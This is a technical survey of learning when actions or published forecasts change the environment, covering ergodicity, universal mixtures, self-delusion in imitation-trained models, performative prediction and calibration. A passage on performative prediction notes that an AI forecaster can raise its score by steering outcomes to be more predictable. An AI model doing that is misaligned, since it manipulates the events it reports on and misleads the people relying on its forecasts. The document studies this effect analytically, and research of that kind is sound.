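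Ryabko avoids the problem by separating learning from acting. His learner first follows a fixed random policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. It then uses the data to find a compact description of its observations, and only after that looks for a good policy. The ideal description retains all the dependence between observations at different times. Suppose the environment is admissible and the learner can get from any state to any other. Ryabko proves that a description that retains all this dependence under the random policy then also does so under every policy that looks only at the current state. The proof uses the fact that two policies give the same conditional probabilities once the actions are known.

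Ryabko has in mind a simulator, where random actions do no harm. In the example above, 1,000 random steps would yield about 350 fewer 1s than 1,000 steps of action 1. He leaves the problem of learning the description and the best policy together to future work.

### Stationary channels with feedback

Information theory offers a definition of a stationary environment that allows for a learner. A channel turns inputs into noisy outputs. With feedback, the sender sees each output before choosing the next input, just as a learner sees each observation before it acts. Young-Han Kim (2007), in *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback*, considers channels of the form

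Yₙ = g(Xₙ₋ₘ, …, Xₙ, Zₙ₋ₘ, …, Zₙ)

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the outputs and Z for the noise. The function g never changes, and the noise is a stationary ergodic process that is independent of the message. The inputs may depend on past outputs, and the outputs need not be stationary.

The environment with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has this form with m = 0. Let the noise be a whole number from 1 to 10, drawn afresh at each step. The output is a 1 if the number is at most 9 after action 1, or at most 2 after action 0. The sequence of numbers has the same probabilities however the learner behaves.

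Kim's definition allows noise with unlimited memory, but the direct effect of an input ends after m steps, which excludes the first-action environment. The equation with F instead has fresh noise at every step and lets its state carry the effect of an action forever.

Even when the inputs and the noise are each ergodic, the outputs may not be. In an example from Kim, the input is either 010101… or 101010…, each with probability 1/2. The noise is drawn independently in the same way. The output is 1 when the input and noise differ and 0 when they match, so any single run produces either all 0s or all 1s. A learner that alternated its actions in this environment would see a constant output and could easily miss that repeating an action would flip the output.

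Independent random inputs prevent this, because they form a jointly ergodic process with any independent stationary ergodic noise. But a learner's actions depend on earlier outputs, and hence on earlier noise, so this result does not cover them. Kim's main theorem allows feedback, but it gives the highest rate of reliable communication over a channel whose properties are known in advance, so the sender has nothing to learn about it.

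### Outside change and change caused by the learner

In these examples, the rule that produces the data never changes, but in practice it may. Chandak and colleagues call this non-stationarity passive when external factors cause it, active when the learner's own past actions do, and hybrid when both do. In their example, a robot performs a task once a day, either by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which reduces later rewards for both walking and running by a small factor.

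Suppose a robot earns a quarter more reward by running than by walking on any given day, but each day of running reduces later rewards by 1%. After 48 days, a robot that always runs has earned less in total than one that always walks. A method that models the decline as externally caused will choose running every day and make the decline worse.

One can separate the two causes by asking whether today's actions affect tomorrow's performance. If the change comes only from outside, a policy's performance tomorrow, given its performance today, has the same distribution whichever policy the robot follows today. Here the distribution depends on today's policy, because walking on the second day earns 8 if the robot walked on the first day and 7.92 if it ran. If the robot has mostly been running, the estimated rewards for walking decline as well, and a trend fitted to them would wrongly predict a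 decline for a robot that only walks.

Chandak and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the data twice. The first correction estimates how well the policy of interest would have performed on each past day, and the second estimates how its performance would have changed if the robot had been following it. Their method assumes that the way performance changes is fixed and that past performance is enough to predict future performance. They acknowledge that a motor that wears out without visible effect and then suddenly breaks violates this assumption. They also note that the cause of the change doesn't matter if the robot keeps following the policy that produced the data.

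The frequency of a bit or the size of a reward can thus drift for several reasons:

| Cause of the drift | Example | What happens to separate averages for each action |
|---|---|---|
| The learner changes its mix of actions | The frequency of 1s rises from 0.55 to 0.9 | They stay near 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Something outside changes | A treatment works less well each winter | They drift whatever the learner does |
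| Past actions have lasting effects | Running wears out the motors | They drift in a way that depends on the actions |

*Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) describes a formal test of the hypothesis that the distribution of the response, given the context and the action, does not change over time. The test compares the data with reorderings of the same data. The hypothesis is true for the bits whose frequency rises from 0.55 to 0.9. It is false for the running robot if the context omits the condition of the motors, even though nothing outside the robot has changed. A rejection therefore doesn't identify the cause, and a robot that has only ever run has no data that could identify it.

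If the state includes the condition of the motors, the robot's environment has a time-invariant kernel. Chandak and colleagues point out that one can treat any source of change as part of an unobserved state, which could even include the date. Requiring a time-invariant kernel therefore rules nothing out unless something else restricts the state. If the state includes the date, no state occurs twice, and past frequencies need not help predict the future.

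### Ergodicity in recent reinforcement learning theory

Reinforcement learning usually supplies the missing restriction by assuming a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) notes that even methods for changing environments normally keep this framework, and proposes an alternative that does not require it. Theorists who use the framework often also assume ergodicity, which they state for one fixed policy at a time. A fixed policy that depends only on the current state turns the environment into a Markov chain with rewards.

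Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call the rewards ergodic if the average over many parallel runs, at any step, equals the average along one infinite run. For a finite chain whose transition probabilities do not change over time, they prove that this holds if the chain can get from every state to every other, does not move in a fixed cycle, and starts from its stationary distribution. A weaker version requires the two averages to agree only in the long run. This holds wherever the chain starts, provided that it does not move in a fixed cycle and has a single group of states that it eventually enters and never leaves (a unichain).

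In one of their examples, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where on average one trip in a hundred ends with a bystander permanently destroying the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. For an intact robot, the expected reward is 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points for a direct trip and 80 for a safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of only 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. In the long run, the average reward per trip is 0 on the direct route and 80 on the safe one.

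A policy can be ergodic and still be bad. Under the direct-route policy, the chain eventually enters the destroyed state from any starting state and never leaves it. The policy therefore meets the unichain condition, and the two averages converge to the same value, zero.

A stricter textbook condition requires a single group of this kind under every policy that assigns one definite action to each state. This rules out the robot's environment, because on the safe route an intact robot stays intact and a destroyed one stays destroyed. Baumann and colleagues consider the condition quite restrictive. They suggest that the best policy will be ergodic, and a learner will converge to it quickly, if the learner can leave every state and reach the group of states in which that policy operates. The robot's environment fails this condition too, because a destroyed robot can't leave its state.

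A fixed policy in a fixed environment may not produce a stationary process. In another of their examples, a player bets all its wealth on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, but typical wealth shrinks by about 5%. Starting from 100, expected wealth after 100 tosses is more than 13,000, while the median is about 0.5.

These conditions all concern a fixed policy, but some learners must keep adapting. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, model such a learner's task as an endless sequence of Markov decision processes. They assume either that each process is unichain under the policy the learner follows in it, or that within each process some policy leads from any state to any other. Neither assumption needs to hold across the whole sequence.

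Rojas and Lee also prove that a problem that requires endless learning can have either an ergodic or a non-ergodic environment. Their ergodic example has one state and two actions, and the better action alternates forever on a fixed schedule. With only one state, the chain is trivially ergodic, but the rewards depend on time and the learner can never settle on one action. In their non-ergodic example, the learner lands at random in one of two states that it can never leave, and the rewards in each keep changing. Ergodicity in these examples describes how the learner can move between states, so it does not imply that the rewards are stationary.

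## What can a universal predictor still learn about an environment it acts on?

In a passive environment, a mixture over a countable list of candidates needs no ergodicity condition for its errors to be bounded. The same bound holds when the learner acts, if the mixture treats actions as inputs rather than predicting them. The bound covers the learner's forecasts about the consequences of what it does, but not about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

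### Why the policy cancels

Take a countable list of environments ν₁, ν₂, … with positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. In the product formula for the probability of a history, the environment contributes one factor for each eₜ, the observation and reward at step t. Write ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) for the product of these factors. The double bar indicates that ν takes the actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities. Kim and Lee define the mixture over environments in this notation:

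ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = w₁ ν₁(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) + w₂ ν₂(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) + …

Suppose the true environment μ is on the list with weight w, and the learner follows some policy π. The true probability of a history is the product of the policy's factors and μ's factors. The mixture's probability for the same history is the product of the same policy factors and ξ's factors. When one is divided by the other, the policy's factors cancel, which leaves

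μ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) / ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) ≤ 1/w

The inequality holds because w times μ is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ. Taking logarithms and averaging over the histories that π and μ produce together gives

Dₙ = the expected value of log₂ [μ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)/ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)] ≤ log₂(1/w)

This is the passive bound again, so the same limits on the expected number of inaccurate forecasts apply.

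*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) calls the actions in this argument "pure spectators". The policy may change over time, be random, or depend on the mixture's own forecasts, as long as it chooses each action based on the history so far. The bound also holds in environments with traps. For example, a delivery robot that wrecks itself on its first trip would soon predict its lack of further rewards almost perfectly.

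### Forecasts over longer horizons

A learner that plans ahead needs forecasts for many steps at once, and small errors in one-step forecasts can add up. Suppose a source always outputs 1. After 999 ones, Laplace's rule gives probability 1000/1001 to the next symbol being 1, but only 1/2 to the next 1,000 symbols all being 1. Its one-step forecasts converge to the truth, but however many ones it sees, it gives probability 0 to the source outputting 1 forever.

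Laplace's rule fails here because it spreads its initial weight evenly and so gives none to the single source that always outputs 1. If a forecaster instead gives that source a weight of 0.01 and Laplace's rule 0.99, the source's weight rises to about 0.91 after 999 ones. The forecaster then assigns at least that probability to all later outcomes being 1.

The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins turns this into a general result, often called merging. Let μ^π and ξ^π be the probabilities of histories when policy π interacts with the true environment and with the mixture. As in the passive case, the theorem applies because the true environment has positive weight. It implies that, with μ^π-probability 1,

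the largest value of |ξ^π(E | hₙ) − μ^π(E | hₙ)| over all events E tends to 0

as n grows. The events may concern the whole infinite future, such as "the average reward will stay above 0.8". A learner that knows its own policy can therefore learn how much discounted reward it will earn by continuing with it. (Discounting gives later rewards less weight, which keeps their sum finite.) Kim and Lee apply the theorem to a learner that forecasts its future reward directly, without modelling the observations. The theorem does not say how long convergence takes, and it compares the two futures only under the policy that the learner actually follows.

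### What the bound omits

In a passive environment, accurate forecasts are enough for good decisions. Hutter considers a learner that chooses whatever minimises expected loss according to the mixture. If the total loss of a learner that knew the source would grow without bound, the ratio of the first learner's total loss to that total tends to 1. In a passive environment, the learner can also work out what its other options would have been worth, as someone who leaves an umbrella at home can when it rains. When actions affect what the learner sees, it gets no such information about the alternatives.

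The expected excess loss at each step is an average over actions, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each one. If the policy never takes an action, the forecast error for that action has weight zero, so the bound does not limit it.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options that each give a reward of 0 or 1. Option A gives 1 half the time, and the learner knows this. Option B actually gives 1 with probability 0.9, but the learner assigns this possibility a weight of 1/14 and assigns the other 13/14 to a model in which B gives 1 with probability 0.2. The learner's expected reward from B is therefore 0.9/14 + 0.2 × 13/14 = 0.25.

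If the learner maximises its next expected reward, it takes A. Both models give the result the same probability, so the weights don't change, and the learner takes A again. Its forecasts are exactly right at every step, as is its forecast that continuing to take A will give an average reward of 0.5. Its excess loss is zero, within the bound of log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits. But accurate prediction does not imply good action. The learner will keep taking A forever, getting 0.4 less reward per step than it would from B, or 400 less over 1,000 steps.

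Very little data would correct the mistake. One success with B would raise its expected reward to 0.38 and a second would raise it to 0.63, and two successes in a row have probability 0.81. If the learner also took B at random with probability 0.01 at every step, errors about B would have a weight of at least 0.01 in the bound. Their expected total would then be at most 3.8/0.01, or about 380 bits, so the forecasts for B would converge. A learner that planned for the next 1,000 steps would choose to try B, because a 1/14 chance of gaining 0.4 a step far outweighs the reward lost in a few tries. But a sufficiently pessimistic prior can keep even a learner that plans ahead from trying B.

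Some trained language models also commit too early. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models bandit problems with ten options and 50 tries. On average over 64 problems, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 of the ten options, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried four. They mostly stopped trying new options after about ten steps and kept to the best one found so far. Ignorance of the right method only partly explains this, because the models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, and when it was correct they still chose the option with the best record 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning increased exploration, but it remained suboptimal.

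Training for reward can also make a model more likely to give up on the best option too early. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models did this more often after training on bandit problems than before. Within a single run, the trained models chose the best option either nearly always or hardly ever.

### When a model also predicts its own actions

The mixture over environments assigns no probabilities to actions, but many sequence models do. A language model, for instance, predicts every word of a dialogue, including its own. One can make such a model act by training it on records of an expert at work and then sampling its prediction of the expert's next action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can give the model false beliefs.

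In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it also correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the choice reveals what the expert knew.

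Now suppose the model has to choose a box. It samples box 1, which has probability 1/2, and adds this action to its history. If it treats the action as the expert's, it predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize. If it had sampled box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

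To avoid it, the model must update only on observations and treat its own actions as interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the value does not depend on the causes that usually determine it. Let θ stand for the hidden fact, here the location of the prize. Ordinary conditioning updates its probability by

new weight of θ ∝ old weight × P(action | θ) × P(outcome | θ, action)

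while the rule for interventions leaves out the factor for the action:

new weight of θ ∝ old weight × P(outcome | θ, action)

Ortega credits this rule to earlier work by Ortega and Braun in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026). Under the rule, choosing box 1 in the box example leaves both locations at probability 1/2, and opening it reveals the true location. A mixture over environments follows the rule automatically, because it has no factors for actions.

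The rule requires knowledge of causes, which the records alone may not supply. The same records could arise if someone placed the prize after seeing which box was chosen. The choice would then determine where the prize is, and the model would be right to predict a prize with certainty.

A longer example from Ortega and colleagues shows how the delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. One of five levers pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates the expert pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The failure cuts the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any one other lever, to a third. But if the model treats its own pull as evidence, the pull multiplies those odds by 6, so they double despite the failure. If the model started with equal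 weights on all five levers, ten such failures in a row would make it more than 99% sure that lever 3 was the best.

A model that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong lever in two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds. When it used the rule for interventions instead, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs. This second version amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were true.

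Self-delusion has little effect if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact that influenced the expert's actions, and none if there is no such fact.

### When an action is evidence

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a learner's own actions can be legitimate evidence. Suppose two copies of the same program must each choose whether to cooperate, without seeing the other's choice. If one copy cooperates, it can infer that the other does too, although neither copy's choice causes the other's. A program that never updated on its own actions would not make this inference.

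The two cases differ in what influences the learner's choice. In the box example, the location of the prize determined the expert's choice but does not influence the learner's. An accurate model of the learner would represent its choice as a coin toss, so conditioning on that choice would leave the probability of a prize at 1/2. With the two copies, the shared program influences both choices. Conditioning on one's own actions is therefore harmless for prediction if the list of candidates includes the true joint behaviour of learner and environment (the grain of truth). A model of the expert does not meet this condition. It gives the frog probability zero, but the learner gets the frog half of the time, and its loss is then infinite.

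The condition is hard for very general learners to meet. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a universal mixture that predicts actions and observations by the same rules. The analysis treats the learner's own actions as if an adversary chose them, because useful guarantees on those actions are hard to find.

There is also disagreement about how the learner should use such evidence. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which favours cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory recommends actions based only on their effects, so it favours defecting if that yields a higher reward whatever the copy does.

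### Learning to act from demonstrations

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that removes the delusion. The model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then states what they would have done. The training loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's answer, and the history continues from the model's action. This method requires an expert to be present during training. Recordings are generally not enough, however many there are, because once the model departs from what the expert did, another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact.

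Ortega's 2026 report proves a guarantee for actions in a different setting. The data contain a series of gaps, such as questions that need an answer. A biased coin flip determines whether the world or the learner fills each gap, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which it will be. When the world fills a gap, the learner observes the result. In this setting, the total expected divergence between the learner's actions and how the world would have filled the gaps is at most r log(1/w), where r is an upper limit on the odds that the learner has to fill a gap.

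If the coin is fair, each gap has a single right answer, and the program that describes the world has weight 2^(−1000), the learner gives at most about 693 wrong answers in expectation, however long the series runs. This guarantee avoids the problem with option B because the learner keeps seeing what belongs in the gaps. But it only ensures that the learner imitates the world, so its actions are as good or as bad as what the world would have written.

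### Self-delusion in trained models

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) measured self-delusion in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The model had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. The training games came from experts who always knew the full code, so a model trained on these games learns that the lock opens once the expert has set the last switches. When the model itself plays, it has to guess the last five digits.

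The researchers compared the model's probability that the lock would open with the true probability, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two agree. The divergence was 1.39 after training on the experts' games. It fell to 0.18 after they trained the model further on its own games, with failures marked as failures. The extra training made the model's forecasts about its own play more accurate but hardly changed its rate of correct solutions, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%.

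Douglas and colleagues also found that a model can wrongly predict its own later actions. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds scores 1, and starting with a heart scores 1 with probability 1/2, whatever cards follow. Anything else scores 0. A model trained on random players' games, when prompted to generate a winning game, starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Random players who start with a diamond usually fail to play two more, so most winners started with a heart. If the model is repeatedly retrained on its own winning games, its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this kind, this retraining converges to an optimal policy if the original players had some chance of taking every action.

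A model can have a low prediction error on recorded data and still be wrong about what actions do. *Do-JEPA* (2026) used synthetic data to test world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action. The model with the lowest prediction error had not learned which part of the situation the action affects.

The evidence for language models is less direct. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models bandit histories from a random policy, with the last action repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, much like the imitator that kept pulling lever 3. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time.

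Some effects of this kind persist in larger models. The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's own chat history. A larger share lowered the model's accuracy at turn 100, and increasing the model's size did not remove the effect. The model may be treating the errors as evidence that it is continuing an unreliable writer's text. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when the models reason in writing before they answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seeing an earlier answer can also raise a model's confidence in it without any new information.

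A language model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can distinguish them from text written by others. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that some models make this distinction implicitly. They had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each model's next-word predictions, which is lower when the model is more certain. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A base model, which had only learned to predict text, showed no such difference.

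This ability does not require practice in acting, since in one family of models the effect appeared after training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. Lower entropy does not show that a model follows the rule for interventions, because a model that treated its own guesses as evidence would also become more certain.

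## What happens when the published forecast itself changes the outcome?

A published forecast can affect the event it predicts, because people may act on it. In the box example, by contrast, the model's random choice of box didn't affect where the prize was. In the simplest case, the forecast is the learner's only action. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the learner announces p. In a passive environment, f is constant. If f rises with p, forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, as with Merton's bank. If f falls as p rises, they tend to be self-defeating, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers onto other roads.

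### Can a public forecast be correct?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. As Perdomo recounts, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, responded by proving that correct public forecasts exist. Their proofs assume that the reaction to the forecast is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

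Suppose that publishing a forecast p for a single event makes the event's probability f(p). The forecast is correct after publication if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Because f(p) is a probability, the gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If f is continuous, the gap must equal zero somewhere between 0 and 1 inclusive, so a correct forecast exists. For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

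Suppose the probability of a traffic jam is

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

so that a jam has probability 0.9 if the forecaster rules it out and 0.3 if the forecaster calls it certain. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives p = 0.5625. If the forecaster announces 56.25% every day, there will be a jam on 56.25% of days.

There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.02 if the published probability of failure is at most 0.2, and with probability 0.98 if it is at least 0.8, with the actual probability rising linearly in between. Then 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 are all correct forecasts, so requiring the forecast to be correct does not determine how likely the bank is to fail.

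If f is not continuous, there may be no fixed point. Suppose drivers stay at home whenever the forecast probability of a jam is 0.5 or more, which makes a jam impossible, and any lower forecast makes a jam certain. Every forecast from 0 to 1 is then wrong. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students with a predicted probability below a fixed threshold. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions later critics who thought continuous reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 argument would rarely apply. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that, in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

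### Refitting the forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know f still has to find the fixed point. The obvious method is to publish a forecast for long enough to measure how often the event occurs, publish that frequency as the next forecast, and repeat. The table shows the results for the response above, for a steeper one (cut off at 0 and 1), and for the drivers with a cutoff.

| Round | f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | f(p) = 1.2 − 1.4p | Cutoff at 0.5 |
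|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4896 | 0.363 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 1 |

With the mild response, each refit multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5625 by 0.6, and after 12 refits the forecast is within 0.001 of that value. The steeper response also has a fixed point, at 0.5, but each refit multiplies the distance from it by 1.4, so within a few more rounds the forecasts reach the ends of the scale and then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. For the bank, refitting leads to 0.02 from just below 0.5 and to 0.98 from just above it.

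### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this analysis to machine-learning models. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They represent such effects by a distribution map D, which takes a model's parameters θ to the distribution D(θ) of the data that arise when the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on its own data:

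PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z is drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on the data point z. A model is performatively optimal if no model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the current one produces, so a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged.

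For a single event, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let the loss be (y − p)². The stable forecasts are then the fixed points of f, but the optimal forecast may be a different one. The expected loss of announcing p is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. For the traffic jam, the fixed point 0.5625 makes the first term zero and has a loss of 0.2461. A forecast of 0.545 has a slightly lower loss, 0.2455, because it raises the probability of a jam to 0.573, which is slightly further from 0.5.

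The difference can be larger. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, people belong to one of two groups, X = 1 or X = −1. The model forecasts a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75% for the group X = 1, which is exactly right. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but the true probability under that forecast is 77%. Its exaggerated forecast makes outcomes more predictable, and this gain outweighs the loss in accuracy.

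An AI system that answers questions about the future can improve its score both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, as a comment on the post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains. The follow-up post, Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, covers training that ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome when computing each update. With squared loss, the derivative is then 2(p − f(p)), where p is the forecast and f(p) is the probability of the outcome once p is published. This derivative is zero only at a fixed point, where p = f(p).

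Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
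- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a unique stable model. For squared loss, β equals γ, so the factor is ε, the steepness of the response, which is 0.6 or 1.4 in the table.

All three conditions are necessary. Suppose the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the data point is always εθ, and the loss is the data point times the parameter. This loss is linear in the parameter, so it has no curvature. The only stable model is θ = 0, but if θ starts slightly above 0, the best model for the resulting data is −1, and retraining then alternates between 1 and −1. This happens for any ε > 0, however small.

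When the loss is strongly convex and people react only weakly to the forecast, a stable model is also nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that the parameters of a stable model and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data, ε measures how strongly the data shift in response to the model, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. When people react strongly, this bound is too loose to be useful.

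### When people remember earlier forecasts

The distribution map assumes that people respond only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, also let the response depend on the current state of the population. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) writes their framework as Dₜ₊₁ = T(Dₜ, θ), where Dₜ is the distribution of the data at time t and T is a fixed rule. This process is Markov if the state is the whole distribution, but the space of distributions usually has infinitely many dimensions.

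Retraining can converge more easily when drivers' habits change gradually. Suppose that each day's probability of a jam is the average of the previous day's probability and the steep response 1.2 − 1.4p, where p is the forecast. If the forecast and the previous day's probability are both 0.55, the new probability is (0.55 + 0.43)/2 = 0.49. If the forecaster then announces 0.49 and keeps updating in the same way, the next probabilities are 0.502 and 0.4996, which approach 0.5. The drivers' habits damp the swings that grew in the table. But the swings would return if the forecaster kept each forecast in place until habits had fully adjusted. Brown and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for convergence, both for ordinary retraining and for a variant that retrains less often.

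Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, place no conditions on how the data respond to the published model. Instead of looking for one stable model, they let the forecaster choose at random among the models it has already used. An algorithm has no regret if its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model on the same data by an amount R that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Standard algorithms achieve this even if the data in each round depend on the model just published. Farina and Perdomo prove that picking one of the T models with equal probability is then stable to within R/T, meaning that no single model has an expected loss more than R/T lower on the data this mixture produces. The proof works because each round's data are drawn from the distribution that the current model induces, so the measured and expected losses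 differ only by chance, and these differences average zero.

One such algorithm refits on the whole history instead of only the latest data. For a single event and squared loss, R is at most 1 + ln T, so after 1,000 rounds the mixture is stable to within about 0.008, whatever f is. A forecaster who faces the drivers with a cutoff, starts at 0.5 and then always announces the past frequency of jams will announce 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on. There is a jam every other day, and the forecasts approach 0.5.

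Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard when εβ/γ exceeds 1, which means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game.

The bound also holds if each round's data depend arbitrarily on every model published so far. However, it compares the learner's models with alternatives on the data that the learner's models produced, so it does not account for how people who remember earlier models would have reacted to the alternatives.

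### Calibrated forecasts against a source that reacts

A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. When drivers use a cutoff of 50%, there is always a jam after a forecast below 50% and never after a forecast of 50% or more, so no one who announces a definite number can be calibrated.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever the source does, provided the source cannot see which forecast was drawn. Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021) gives a simple method. Suppose there have been three more traffic jams than expected on days with a forecast of 0.5, and one fewer than expected on days with a forecast of 0.6. The forecaster announces 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.6 with probability 3/4, so that the two errors cancel on average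 (1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1). But drivers who hear the announcement can cause a jam after 0.5 and avoid one after 0.6, and either response increases the error for that forecast.

Scoring nearby forecasts together avoids this problem. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, proved that deterministic forecasts can guarantee this smooth version of calibration even if each outcome can depend on the forecast made for it. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) points out that the usual measure gives every forecast value its own bin, so tiny changes in the forecasts can alter the score drastically. The smooth measure treats days with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.499 almost as one group, so the forecasts count as well calibrated if half of those days have a jam.

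In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, published a very simple method of this kind. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain the idea with a single running total E, the sum of y − p over all past days. After a new forecast and outcome,

new E² = E² + 2E(y − p) + (y − p)²

E is the sum of past outcomes minus the sum of past forecasts, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster announces 1 if E is zero or positive, meaning past forecasts have not been too high overall, and 0 if E is negative. If d is the day's outcome minus its forecast, the new value of E² is (E + d)² = E² + 2Ed + d². The middle term cannot be positive, whatever happens next, and d² is at most 1, so E² grows by at most 1 a day. After T days, the average forecast is therefore within 1/√T of the frequency of the event.

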